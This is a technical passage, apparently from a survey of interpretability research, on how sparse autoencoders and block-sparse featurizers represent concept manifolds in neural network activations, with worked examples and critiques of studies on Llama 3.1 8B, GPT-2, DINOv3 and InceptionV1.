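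A high mixing score doesn't prove that classes overlap. Suppose two classes differ by exactly 1 in one coordinate and vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, in 200 others. Distances depend almost entirely on those 200, and in a sample of 1,000 points per class, nearly half of the nearest neighbours belong to the wrong class. Yet a flat boundary on the first coordinate separates the classes without error. Investigators need both tests because each can detect a separation that the other misses.

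### Whether some entanglement helps

Separating classes completely, with each in a tight cluster far from the rest, can discard useful information. If a network maps all dogs to one point, for example, a later classifier can't tell breeds apart. Some mixing between classes may be necessary to keep features that cut across them, such as pose or colour.

The available evidence supports this idea only indirectly, because it concerns compression within classes rather than neighbour mixing. In the 2025 study, Chou and colleagues varied how strongly training changed the features of networks learning CIFAR-10, then froze the features and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Stronger feature learning helped at first, but at the highest settings accuracy dropped sharply on the new classes while accuracy on the original classes did not. In VGG-11, the drop came with a larger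 radius and greater centre–axis alignment for the new classes.

In their 2026 study of generalisation failures, Chou and colleagues looked for warning signs in the original classes alone. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, all with test accuracies between 88% and 95%. Networks whose classes had a lower effective dimension and utility did worse on new classes, and these measures predicted that better than test accuracy did. An untrained network has a very high dimension but generalises badly, so the pattern applies only to networks that already perform well on their original task.

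They then tried to predict which of two published sets of weights for an ImageNet classifier would do better on nine new datasets. The two measures agreed on a winner for 14 of 20 architectures, and for those 14 they were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37% of cases. However, the measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 (67%). The result is good evidence against choosing a model by ImageNet accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that geometry can predict which weights will do better in each case.

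The pattern also held only for new classes. When the images were corrupted versions of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Earlier work that Chou and colleagues cite found that a network with tightly collapsed classes can transfer well if it trained on enough classes. So how much variation a network should keep within its classes depends on what it will have to distinguish later.

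## What sparse autoencoders return when a concept is a manifold

The measurements described so far need labels, either for a concept's values or for the class of each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels, but investigators then have to work out what its atoms represent. One atom is enough for a concept that is a single direction, but an SAE can represent a manifold in at least three ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, shattering and dilution. All three can give a low reconstruction error, so investigators can't tell from the error which one an SAE has learned.

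### Three codes for one circle

In capture, a small fixed group of atoms, no more than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on the manifold. For example, a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 2) has the points (2 + cos θ, 2 + sin θ). The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct each point exactly with the values 2 + cos θ and 2 + sin θ. Around the circle, each value rises and falls once between 1 and 3, so both atoms are always active. Neither atom represents a particular part of the circle, but their values together give the position of each point on it.

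The position of the centre matters because an atom's value can't be negative. If the centre were at the origin, the same two atoms could rebuild only the quarter of the circle between them. Adding the atoms (−1, 0) and (0, −1) covers the rest, with at most two atoms active at a time. This takes four atoms for two dimensions, so it isn't strictly capture, but it is just as easy to read because each pair of opposite atoms represents one signed coordinate.

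In shattering, separate atoms cover separate regions. For example, eight atoms might point 45 degrees apart around a circle centred at the origin, with only the nearest one active. Each atom is then active only when θ is within 22.5 degrees of its direction, and its activation peaks when θ matches that direction. Eight atoms leave 5% of the squared length unexplained, and 24 atoms leave 0.6%.

In dilution, many atoms cover each region. Suppose 24 atoms point 15 degrees apart and each is active within 45 degrees of its direction. Six atoms are then active at almost every point, although two would be enough. If the six contribute equally, each has a value of about 0.18. Each atom is sometimes active with ten of the others and never with the remaining 13.

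Bhalla and colleagues call both shattering and dilution "tiling." They compare tiling to the place cells of the hippocampus, neurons that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings and that together encode its location.

### When a dictionary guarantees capture

Bhalla and colleagues proved a theorem about when capture must occur. It uses the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms:

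μ = max |D_i · D_j|, over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, which may be shifted away from the origin.
2. The dictionary contains a set S* of k atoms that span this subspace.
3. μ < 1/(2k − 1).
4. The reconstruction error is at most λ at every point x of the manifold.

The atoms in S* are then enough on their own:

‖x − Σ z_i D_i‖ ≤ Cλ, summed over i in S*,

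where C depends only on μ and k. In words, if the right atoms exist and no two atoms in the dictionary are too similar, an accurate sparse code has to use the same k atoms for the whole manifold. For k = 2, μ must be below 1/3, so any two atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees from parallel. For k = 6, the limit is 1/11, or 84.8 degrees.

The second condition takes those k atoms as given, but whether training produces them is much of what an investigator wants to find out. The third fails as soon as an SAE starts to tile, because among any three directions in a plane, at least two have an absolute dot product of 0.5 or more. Since μ is a maximum over the whole dictionary, a single pair of near-duplicates breaks the condition.

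The proof also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time and can give them negative values. The trained encoder computes all the values in one step and can't use negative ones.

The theorem covers one manifold at a time, but activations usually contain several. The classical result behind it also applies to a sum of points from several manifolds if k is the total number of atoms needed for all of them. In the earlier example of 64 active concepts with three dimensions each, k is 192 and the limit on μ is 1/383, or 0.0026. By the Welch–Rankin bound, 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence μ of at least 0.0146, so no dictionary of that size could meet the condition. Recovery may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

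### The test with 48 known manifolds

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known manifolds, six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred each manifold at the origin, scaled them all to the same average size and oriented each one's span at random. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, with very little noise added.

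They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest values. K, which is distinct from the embedding dimension k, ranged from 3 to 25.

Their main score, restricted R², measures how well n atoms can rebuild one manifold:

1. Take all activations in which the manifold is active, along with its true contribution to each.
2. Choose the atom whose direction explains the most variance in these contributions, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are n atoms.
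3. Set the values of all other atoms to zero and decode.
4. Compute R² = 1 − (squared error against the true contributions) / (variance of the true contributions).

A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates capture. The score was highest when K, the number of active atoms, was about 4. When fewer atoms were active, the manifolds shattered across unrelated groups, and when more were active, redundant atoms fired at each point (dilution).

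Lack of space can't explain the tiling. The embedding dimensions of the eight types add up to 21, so the 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available. By Bhalla and colleagues' definition, the test therefore doesn't involve superposition, and it doesn't show what SAEs do when the manifolds need more dimensions than the space has.

A readable code can still get a low score. For a circle centred at the origin, the four-atom code with opposite pairs scores only 0.5 at n = 2, because the two chosen atoms rebuild only the positive half of each coordinate. The opposite atoms explain no remaining variance, so the procedure does not favour them next. Checking for opposite pairs therefore helps avoid wrongly concluding from a low score that an SAE has tiled a manifold.

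The peak at K = 4 is also puzzling, because four manifolds with an average of 2.6 dimensions need about ten atoms, and K = 4 allows only one per manifold. When Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms fire together, the groups were cleanest for K between about 8 and 16.

### What SAEs do in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text and either 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. They compared five designs:

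- the standard SAE, which penalises the sum of the values;
- TopK;
- BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active atoms across a batch of inputs;
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom;
- Matryoshka, which arranges its atoms in nested groups.

The analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Prompts that varied one concept, such as temperature, colour or year, traced out each manifold.

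Averaged over manifolds and designs, the restricted score kept rising as atoms were added, well past the embedding dimension, before it levelled off. No small group of atoms accounted for a manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds. That seems likely, but the strength of the conclusion depends on the embedding dimension, which is hard to determine for real concepts. Modell, for example, used about 30 dimensions for places in the United States. Pairs of opposite atoms could also double the number of atoms needed, even without tiling.

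More direct evidence comes from tuning curves, which plot an atom's value against the value of the concept. When the concept was the calendar year, the curves were smooth, local and overlapping. Most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. An investigator who found only the atom for years ending in 7 would have little reason to connect it with a representation of time.

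The last-digit atoms have a simpler explanation, however. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits "1987" into two tokens, "198" and "7", and the study recorded activations at the last token. An atom that fires on years ending in 7 may just be detecting the token "7".

For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the space of the first three principal components and coloured each point by its most active atom. Different atoms were selective for different days. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs divided it with straight boundaries.

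Whether a separate atom for each day is a failure depends on the concept. If the weekdays are seven ordered points with nothing between them, as the tests by Gupta and colleagues suggest, a Tuesday atom correctly describes one value but leaves out that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Diluted atoms are harder to name. In the 24-atom example, an atom that points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday fires on both days, but a label based on its strongest examples could easily mention only one.

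### Why tiling can lower the training loss

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained standard SAEs on a single circle. The loss fell slightly as the SAEs covered the circle with more atoms, each active on a shorter arc. The sparsity penalty explains why. If n evenly spaced atoms rebuild each point exactly from the two nearest atoms, their values add up to an average of

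tan(π/n) / (π/n).

The penalty is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the only benefit of the extra atoms is a smaller penalty.

Those atoms could have represented something else. Suppose the penalty has weight 0.1 and a rare on-or-off feature has strength 1. An atom for this feature reduces the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs, because it removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1. Going from four to eight atoms on the circle reduces the loss by 0.022 per occurrence, or 0.0055 per added atom. The added atoms therefore reduce the loss more on the circle only if its concept is more than about 165 times as common as the rare feature. For the step from eight to 24 atoms, the concept must be about 2,900 times as common. Frequency differences this large are common in text.

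Michaud and colleagues turned this trade-off into a general model. If feature i occurs with probability p_i and receives n_i atoms, training minimises

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N,

where L_i is the loss on that feature and N is the total number of atoms. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so an ever larger share of the atoms goes to common manifolds. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

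Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05 and the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms. But when points also varied in distance from the origin, as they do when a feature varies in intensity, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. These SAEs had apparently learned the code with opposite pairs. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against the pathological case.

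A likely reason is that a fixed threshold can't keep an atom local at every intensity. An atom that fires within 22.5 degrees of its direction at radius 1 fires within 62.5 degrees at radius 2 and not at all at radius 0.5. This argument doesn't apply to TopK SAEs because, without biases, doubling an activation doubles every encoder output, so TopK selects the same atoms. Michaud and colleagues tested only the standard and JumpReLU designs, so their reassuring result may not apply to the TopK SAEs that many researchers now use.

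Their evidence from trained SAEs is also mixed. Heavy tiling should leave many atoms with a close neighbour, but they found few such atoms in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found a meaningful share in an image classifier, though these may have been duplicates. They also estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly the firing frequency of Gemma Scope atoms falls with rank, measuring slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate doesn't help settle the question.

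### Different atoms from different training runs

If many sets of atoms can represent the same manifold about equally well, the random starting point may decide which set an SAE learns. However, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training runs as robust to the random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the dictionary directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these atoms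 had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description does not show that an atom will appear in another run.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable atoms, reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable atoms damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments or punctuation.

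Although the individual atoms changed from run to run, the subspace they spanned stayed largely the same. We would expect this if SAEs choose different axes for the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

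This supports an explanation based on shared dimensions, but not one that requires curvature, because all 100 features were straight directions. In GPT-2, the unstable atoms had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, far more than any one concept discussed so far spans. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that every unstable atom arises this way.

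The usual matching rule, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, can't detect rotation between runs even in the simplest geometric case, where atoms are evenly spaced around a circle. With four or more atoms, every direction in the circle's plane is within 45 degrees of an atom. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so every atom passes the threshold however far the tiling has rotated. Atoms that fail must come from larger spans, uneven tilings or mixtures with other concepts.

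Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that the atoms matched poorly, but the coordinates the SAEs gave to points on a known manifold matched well. This fits the geometric explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a manifold accurately must preserve the positions of its points and therefore agree to some extent.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

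Atoms also change with dictionary size. In feature splitting, one atom in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower atoms in a larger one. For example, an atom for mathematics might split into atoms for algebra and geometry.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger SAEs only split what smaller ones already contain. They added atoms from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and treated an atom as new information if it improved the reconstruction and as a duplicate if it made the reconstruction worse. They found both kinds in GPT-2, so not all the extra atoms were finer tiles of a manifold the smaller SAE already covered.

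Some atoms in the larger SAEs resembled several atoms in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to composition, in which one atom represents a combination of features. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, all with perpendicular directions. Six atoms can represent every input, but a blue square activates two of them, with values that add up to 2. With nine atoms, one for each combination, it activates only one, with a value of 1.41. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, and it split an "Einstein" atom into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

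Composition is easy to confuse with tiling. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by the average cosine between each atom and its most similar neighbour. The 24 atoms that tile a circle would score 0.97, even though none combines two concepts.

Feature absorption makes an atom that looks reliable miss some inputs, because a more specific atom represents the feature for those inputs instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an atom in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that fires on words beginning with S but didn't fire on "short". An atom specific to the word "short" fired instead, and its direction had a small "starts with S" component. When they removed that component, switching off the "short" atom no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

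An experiment with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four atoms reproduced absorption. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE learned an atom for the combination and stopped using the general atom in those cases. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because the combined atom needs a value of 1.41, while two separate atoms need values that add up to 2. Absorption can therefore occur without a manifold or overlapping features.

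### Whether geometry is the explanation

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain several known problems with SAEs, including unstable dictionaries and atoms that are hard to label, but they don't test this explanation against other causes. The four-feature experiment shows that hierarchy is enough to cause absorption. Tiling doesn't require hierarchy, since it also occurs in their artificial data, where they chose the active manifolds at random, without any hierarchy or systematic correlation.

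Absorption and instability also change in opposite directions as more atoms are active per token. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with fewer active atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable atoms rose from 5% to 12% as K, the number of active atoms per token, went from 32 to 80. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher K. On this evidence, they concluded that absorption is probably not the main cause of instability.

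The stability of atoms depends as much on the training objective as on the data. On the same GPT-2 layer, standard SAEs had fewer than 1% unstable atoms, although they explained less of the variance. The activations had the same geometry, so geometry can't fully explain the instability. At most, it allows several equivalent codes, and some objectives select among them more consistently than others.

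A wrong sparsity setting is harder to rule out. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, so tuning K alone is unlikely to remove it. Dilution might be more sensitive to K, since capture in the artificial data was best within a narrow range of K. In Llama 3.1 8B, no one knows how many concepts are active on a typical token or how many dimensions they need, so we can't determine the right K independently.

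The pressure towards sparsity underlies all these explanations. A dedicated atom reduces the sparsity penalty in the same way for a point on a circle, a word with a known first letter and a blue square. The experiments show that each kind of data can cause problems on its own, but not how much each contributes in a language model. A good start on measuring this would be to use artificial data that adds curvature, hierarchy and correlation one at a time, with the frequencies and K held fixed.

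An investigator can often tell the causes apart for a single atom by looking at inputs where it should fire but doesn't. If the atom that fires instead represents a neighbouring value, such as the next decade, the SAE has probably tiled a manifold. If it represents something narrower and has a component along a probe for the general concept, absorption is more likely.

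## Recovering a whole manifold from its fragments

When an SAE has tiled a manifold, an investigator can either regroup the atoms or train a different extractor that keeps each manifold in one piece. Regrouping takes less work because the atoms already exist, often with descriptions. A new extractor requires a training run and makes those descriptions useless, but its results don't depend on how the old SAE divided the manifold. If the investigator already knows the concept's values, they can skip both and fit the manifold directly from labelled prompts.

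### Which atoms belong together

Regrouping needs a measure of how strongly two atoms are related. Bhalla and colleagues compared five:

- cosine similarity between the atoms' directions;
- conditional co-activation, the probability that one atom fires given that the other does;
- Pearson correlation between the atoms' values;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two atoms fire together with how often they would if they were independent;
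- couplings from an Ising model, described below.

Using labels, they picked the three atoms that best represented each of three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B: colours, weekdays and temperature. A good measure should relate the nine pairs of atoms from the same manifold strongly and the 27 pairs from different manifolds weakly. Conditional co-activation and the Ising couplings separated the groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them.

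Cosine similarity can fail to show that two atoms belong to the same manifold. When 24 atoms tile a circle, neighbouring atoms are nearly parallel, but atoms a quarter-turn apart have a cosine of 0, just as unrelated atoms at right angles do. Cosine similarity can still work if the clustering method links neighbours into a chain, which is how Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle in GPT-2.

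Pearson correlation is poor at detecting atoms that exclude each other. If two atoms each fire on 0.2% of tokens and never together, their correlation is only about −0.002. Conditional co-activation has a similar weakness. When an SAE has shattered a manifold, conditional co-activation is 0 for most pairs of its atoms, and 0 is hard to distinguish from the 0.2% expected of unrelated atoms. Its success with nine atoms may therefore not carry over to shattered manifolds.

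### The Ising model

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, where it describes many small parts that each point up or down. Bhalla and colleagues set s_i to +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, ignoring the atom's value. The probability of a pattern of active and inactive atoms is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The field h_i accounts for how often atom i fires, and the coupling J_ij for how strongly atoms i and j affect each other's chances of firing when the states of all other atoms are held fixed. If two atoms fire together only because each tends to fire with a third, their coupling is 0.

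With only two atoms, the coupling is

J = ¼ log(p_both p_neither / (p_first only p_second only)).

Suppose two atoms each fire on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they fire together on 1% of tokens and J is 0. If they fire together on 5%, J is 0.71, and if they fire together on 0.1%, J is −0.63.

The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. In capture, the same atoms fire at every point, so their couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, one atom's firing rules out the others, so the couplings are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by the average sign of its couplings, which is near 1 for capture, near −1 for shattering and in between for dilution. In the earlier diluted code with 24 atoms, the average sign would be (10 − 13)/23, or −0.13, if each atom had positive couplings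 with the ten it sometimes fires with and negative ones with the other 13.

To find groups without labels, they fit the couplings by predicting each atom's state from the states of the others, which avoids summing over every possible pattern of states. A standard algorithm then divides the atoms into strongly coupled communities, counting both positive and negative couplings. Finally, they run PCA on each community's values and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

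### What regrouping found, and why it is unreliable

Bhalla and colleagues applied this procedure to one of their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a BatchTopK model with 32,768 atoms. The procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities. It also found a manifold they hadn't looked for, which encodes how much measurement error and imprecision a scientific text describes. These examples show that the method can find manifolds, but not how often it returns a meaningless group.

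They call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Some atoms respond to several concepts, which blurs the pattern of joint firing, and a procedure that puts each atom in a single community can't represent these atoms correctly. They also believe current SAEs represent manifolds by dilution, which, unlike capture and shattering, doesn't give well-defined communities.

Negative couplings are also hard to estimate. With 64 of 32,768 atoms active on an average token, two typical unrelated atoms fire together about four times in a million tokens. In a sample of that size, about 2% of such pairs would never fire together, just by chance. The dictionary has about 537 million pairs, so millions of unrelated pairs could look mutually exclusive.

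Correlations between concepts can also cause errors. The Ising model removes indirect links that run through other atoms, but an atom for "December" and one for "Christmas" can still have a strong direct coupling without belonging to the same manifold. A shared topic that no atom represents can also produce a strong coupling between atoms from different manifolds.

After grouping the atoms, the investigator still has to recover the manifold's shape. For weekdays and colours, Bhalla and colleagues recovered it most faithfully by projecting activations onto the span of the group's atoms. Using the atoms' values as coordinates, or adding up only those atoms' contributions, worked less well. However, the projection also picks up any other concept that shares dimensions with the group, so the investigator should first check how much the span overlaps with other concepts.

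### Why a sum of manifolds calls for blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the extractor instead. It treats an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds, so the extractor has to determine which manifolds are active and the position on each. Few manifolds are active at once, so the code for which ones are active should be sparse. But there is no reason for a position on a manifold to have many zero coordinates, and a standard SAE applies its sparsity penalty to both.

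The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that each manifold lies in a flat subspace with b dimensions. Give it a block of b perpendicular unit vectors, D_g, so that b coordinates, z_g, specify its contribution z_g D_g.
2. Assume that each manifold is active with probability p, independently of the others. When it is active, every point in a ball of radius R and volume V is equally likely.
3. Add random noise with variance σ² in every direction.
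4. For an observed activation x and a known dictionary D, find the most probable code z.

The last step amounts to minimising

½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p).

The first term comes from the noise. The second arises because switching on a block lowers the code's prior probability by the same factor wherever in the ball the point lies. For example, if σ² and p are both 0.01 and the manifold lies within a disc of radius 1, λ is 0.057, so switching on the block is worthwhile whenever it lowers the first term by more than 0.057.

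This removes the incentive to tile the manifold. On the weekday circle, a standard SAE can lower its penalty by giving Tuesday its own atom, but with a two-dimensional block the penalty is the same for every day.

The derivation takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't prove that training will find the right blocks. It also treats every point in the ball as equally likely, whereas a circle fills almost none of its disc. A block therefore gives a candidate span, and the investigator still has to fit the curve within it and test whether the curve is real.

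### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of active blocks is too slow in general, because the number of combinations is enormous. Fel and colleagues therefore built three extractors, which they call block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), that approximate the answer in one step:

- The Vanilla BSF computes the code with a freely learned linear encoder and keeps a fixed number of blocks, those whose coordinates have the largest norm.
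- The Grassmannian BSF selects blocks in the same way, but the directions in each block must be perpendicular and the encoder must use the same directions as the dictionary, apart from one overall scale.
- The Group Lasso BSF subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm and switches the block off if nothing is left. With a threshold of 1, the coordinates (3, 4) have their norm reduced from 5 to 4 and become (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0). Training also penalises the sum of the norms.

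None of them uses a ReLU, so coordinates can be negative. Two directions can therefore represent a whole circle centred at the origin, without the pairs of opposite atoms that a standard SAE would use.

The coordinates within a block are defined only up to a rotation. If we rotate a block's directions and apply the matching rotation to its coordinates, the contribution z_g D_g stays the same, and so does the norm that decides whether the block is active. The first coordinate therefore has no special meaning, so it is a mistake to compare it between two training runs. The norm, however, measures how strongly the concept is present.

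Fel and colleagues run PCA on the block's contributions to choose axes. This orders the axes by variance, but it can't determine them for an evenly filled circle, where every direction has the same variance. An investigator can still measure the angle between two inputs, but needs a labelled example, such as an input known to represent Monday, to set the starting point and a second one to set the direction around the circle.

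### Tests on artificial data

Fel and colleagues built activations in 128 dimensions from 128 known factors, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and tori. Each activation was the sum of four points, each from a different factor. The dimensions of the factors' spans add up to nearly 240, so this test involves superposition, unlike the earlier one with 48 manifolds.

For each factor, they found the block whose firing best predicted when the factor was active and measured how well that block alone rebuilt the factor's contribution. The three BSFs had an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97, and a method given the true active subspaces reached 0.99. A TopK SAE reached only about 0.53, even though it was scored using as many atoms as each factor had dimensions. This SAE could use negative values, so pairs of opposite atoms don't explain its low score.

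The data matched the method's assumptions almost exactly. The factors were active independently and had random orientations and equal average sizes, and the data had no noise. The researchers reported each extractor at its best settings. The Vanilla BSF's best settings were four active blocks, the true number of active factors, and four dimensions per block, enough for any single factor. The result shows that BSFs can recover such manifolds when they exist, but it is not evidence that real activations have this structure.

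### Why one component per point can't recover a sum

Fel and colleagues also tested two other extractors with multi-dimensional units. One, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), assumes that each activation comes from a single component, which has its own centre and low-dimensional subspace. When several components could plausibly have produced an activation, MFA averages their reconstructions with weights that sum to 1.

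Suppose the weekday and month circles lie in perpendicular planes, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0) and January at (0, 0, 1, 0). An activation that contains both is (1, 0, 1, 0). If one component covers weekdays and another covers months, their reconstructions are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The best weighted average is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. The weights represent uncertainty about which concept is present, so they can't represent both concepts being present at once.

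A mixture could instead have a component for every combination of concepts, but choosing four of 128 factors gives more than ten million combinations. Each component would describe a combination, so none would describe weekdays alone. Bhalla and colleagues proved a related result for dictionaries of points. If such a dictionary covers the sums of points from two perpendicular circles of radius 1, one of them for weekdays, each of its points is about 1 or more away from the weekday circle. Classical manifold learning and subspace clustering usually assume one manifold per point too, so they aren't a simple alternative.

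In the toy test, MFA's average R² was about 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept its subspaces but added their contributions instead of averaging them, the score rose to about 0.88. MFA had therefore learned useful subspaces, although adding their contributions contradicts the model's assumption. The other extractor, SMixAE, which passes activations through many small groups of units, scored 0.71. Its score rose to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed negative values and selected the active groups separately for each input. Fel and colleagues reran these competing methods themselves.

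### Blocks in a vision model

The factors behind real activations aren't known, and reconstruction error can't be used to rank the extractors because it falls whenever a dictionary has more blocks, larger blocks or more active blocks. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the extractors by how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total covers the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They used DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and allowed 20% of the variance to go unexplained, since errors of that size barely affected image classification and segmentation.

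Blocks can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to list the active units. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes 164 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same number of directions has 24,576 atoms, and specifying which 48 are active takes 497 bits.

The Grassmannian BSF gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity level, and the shortest came from blocks of two to four dimensions. But each comparison fixed the number of units and of active units, so listing the active units took the same number of bits for both, and the SAE had fewer directions than the BSF. The bit count includes the BSF's extra directions, but an SAE with the same total number of directions would be a more natural comparison. For the Vanilla BSF, the best block size was between one and three, and a BSF with a block size of one is an SAE. Fel and colleagues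 trust the direction of the effect more than any particular size.

They then measured how many dimensions each block uses, mainly by its stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's coordinates divided by the variance along the most variable direction. The stable rank levelled off at about three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. They concluded that concepts in DINOv3 are roughly three-dimensional on average.

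The figure of three depends heavily on the choice of measure. It is a stable rank, which is low whenever one direction dominates, even if many others matter. In the same study, Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 available dimensions had an effective rank of about ten. The stable rank is therefore a better guide to how concentrated the variance is than to how many dimensions to keep.

Some individual blocks are convincing. Fel and colleagues rendered 12 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, with the sun at different positions. One block's norm followed the scene's brightness, and another block followed the size of the shadows. The researchers found these two by ranking all blocks on how closely they tracked the lighting, but the pattern held for every object.

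### The curve manifold in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Earlier researchers found that these neurons span the full circle of orientations with some gaps, and that SAE atoms fill most of the gaps with additional curve detectors. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that was active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole family.

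As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. This loop can be split into harmonics, where harmonic ω goes round its own plane ω times per full turn. The first three contained 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second harmonic is the same for two curves that differ by 180 degrees, which could explain why some of the neurons respond to both. The loop also shows how stable rank can understate dimensionality. Capturing 89% of the loop's variance takes six dimensions, but its stable rank is only 3.4 if each harmonic's variance is spread evenly over its plane.

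A Fourier analysis can find some variance in every harmonic, so as a control, the same block received an artificial input containing only the first harmonic plus noise, with as much variance outside the first harmonic as the real input had. The second and third harmonics then each held 0.04% of the variance. The network's activations before extraction contained even larger shares of both, so the block didn't create these harmonics.

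This control rules out noise, but not a population of separate detectors. If each detector responded like the positive half of a cosine centred on its preferred orientation, an evenly spaced set would trace a loop with 15% of its variance in the second harmonic. Fel and colleagues describe the many SAE atoms as an artefact of the extractor, which is plausible for the atoms, but the detector neurons are part of the network. A ring of detectors and a loop through activation space can describe the same activations, and the block's main advantage is that it groups the whole family together.

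### Splitting the space into perpendicular subspaces

Another way to avoid relying on single directions is to divide the entire activation space into subspaces. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn rotate the space, split its coordinates into groups, and train the rotation to bring each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every group.

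The earlier example with two games shows why this can work. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" lie in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" lie on the remaining axis. If each feature varies in strength and the cut separates the plane from the axis, the points projected onto the plane lie on three rays, so neighbours are close. A cut that mixes the games spreads the points over a plane, so neighbours are further apart. The method starts with small groups of equal size and merges two whenever their mutual information stays above a threshold.

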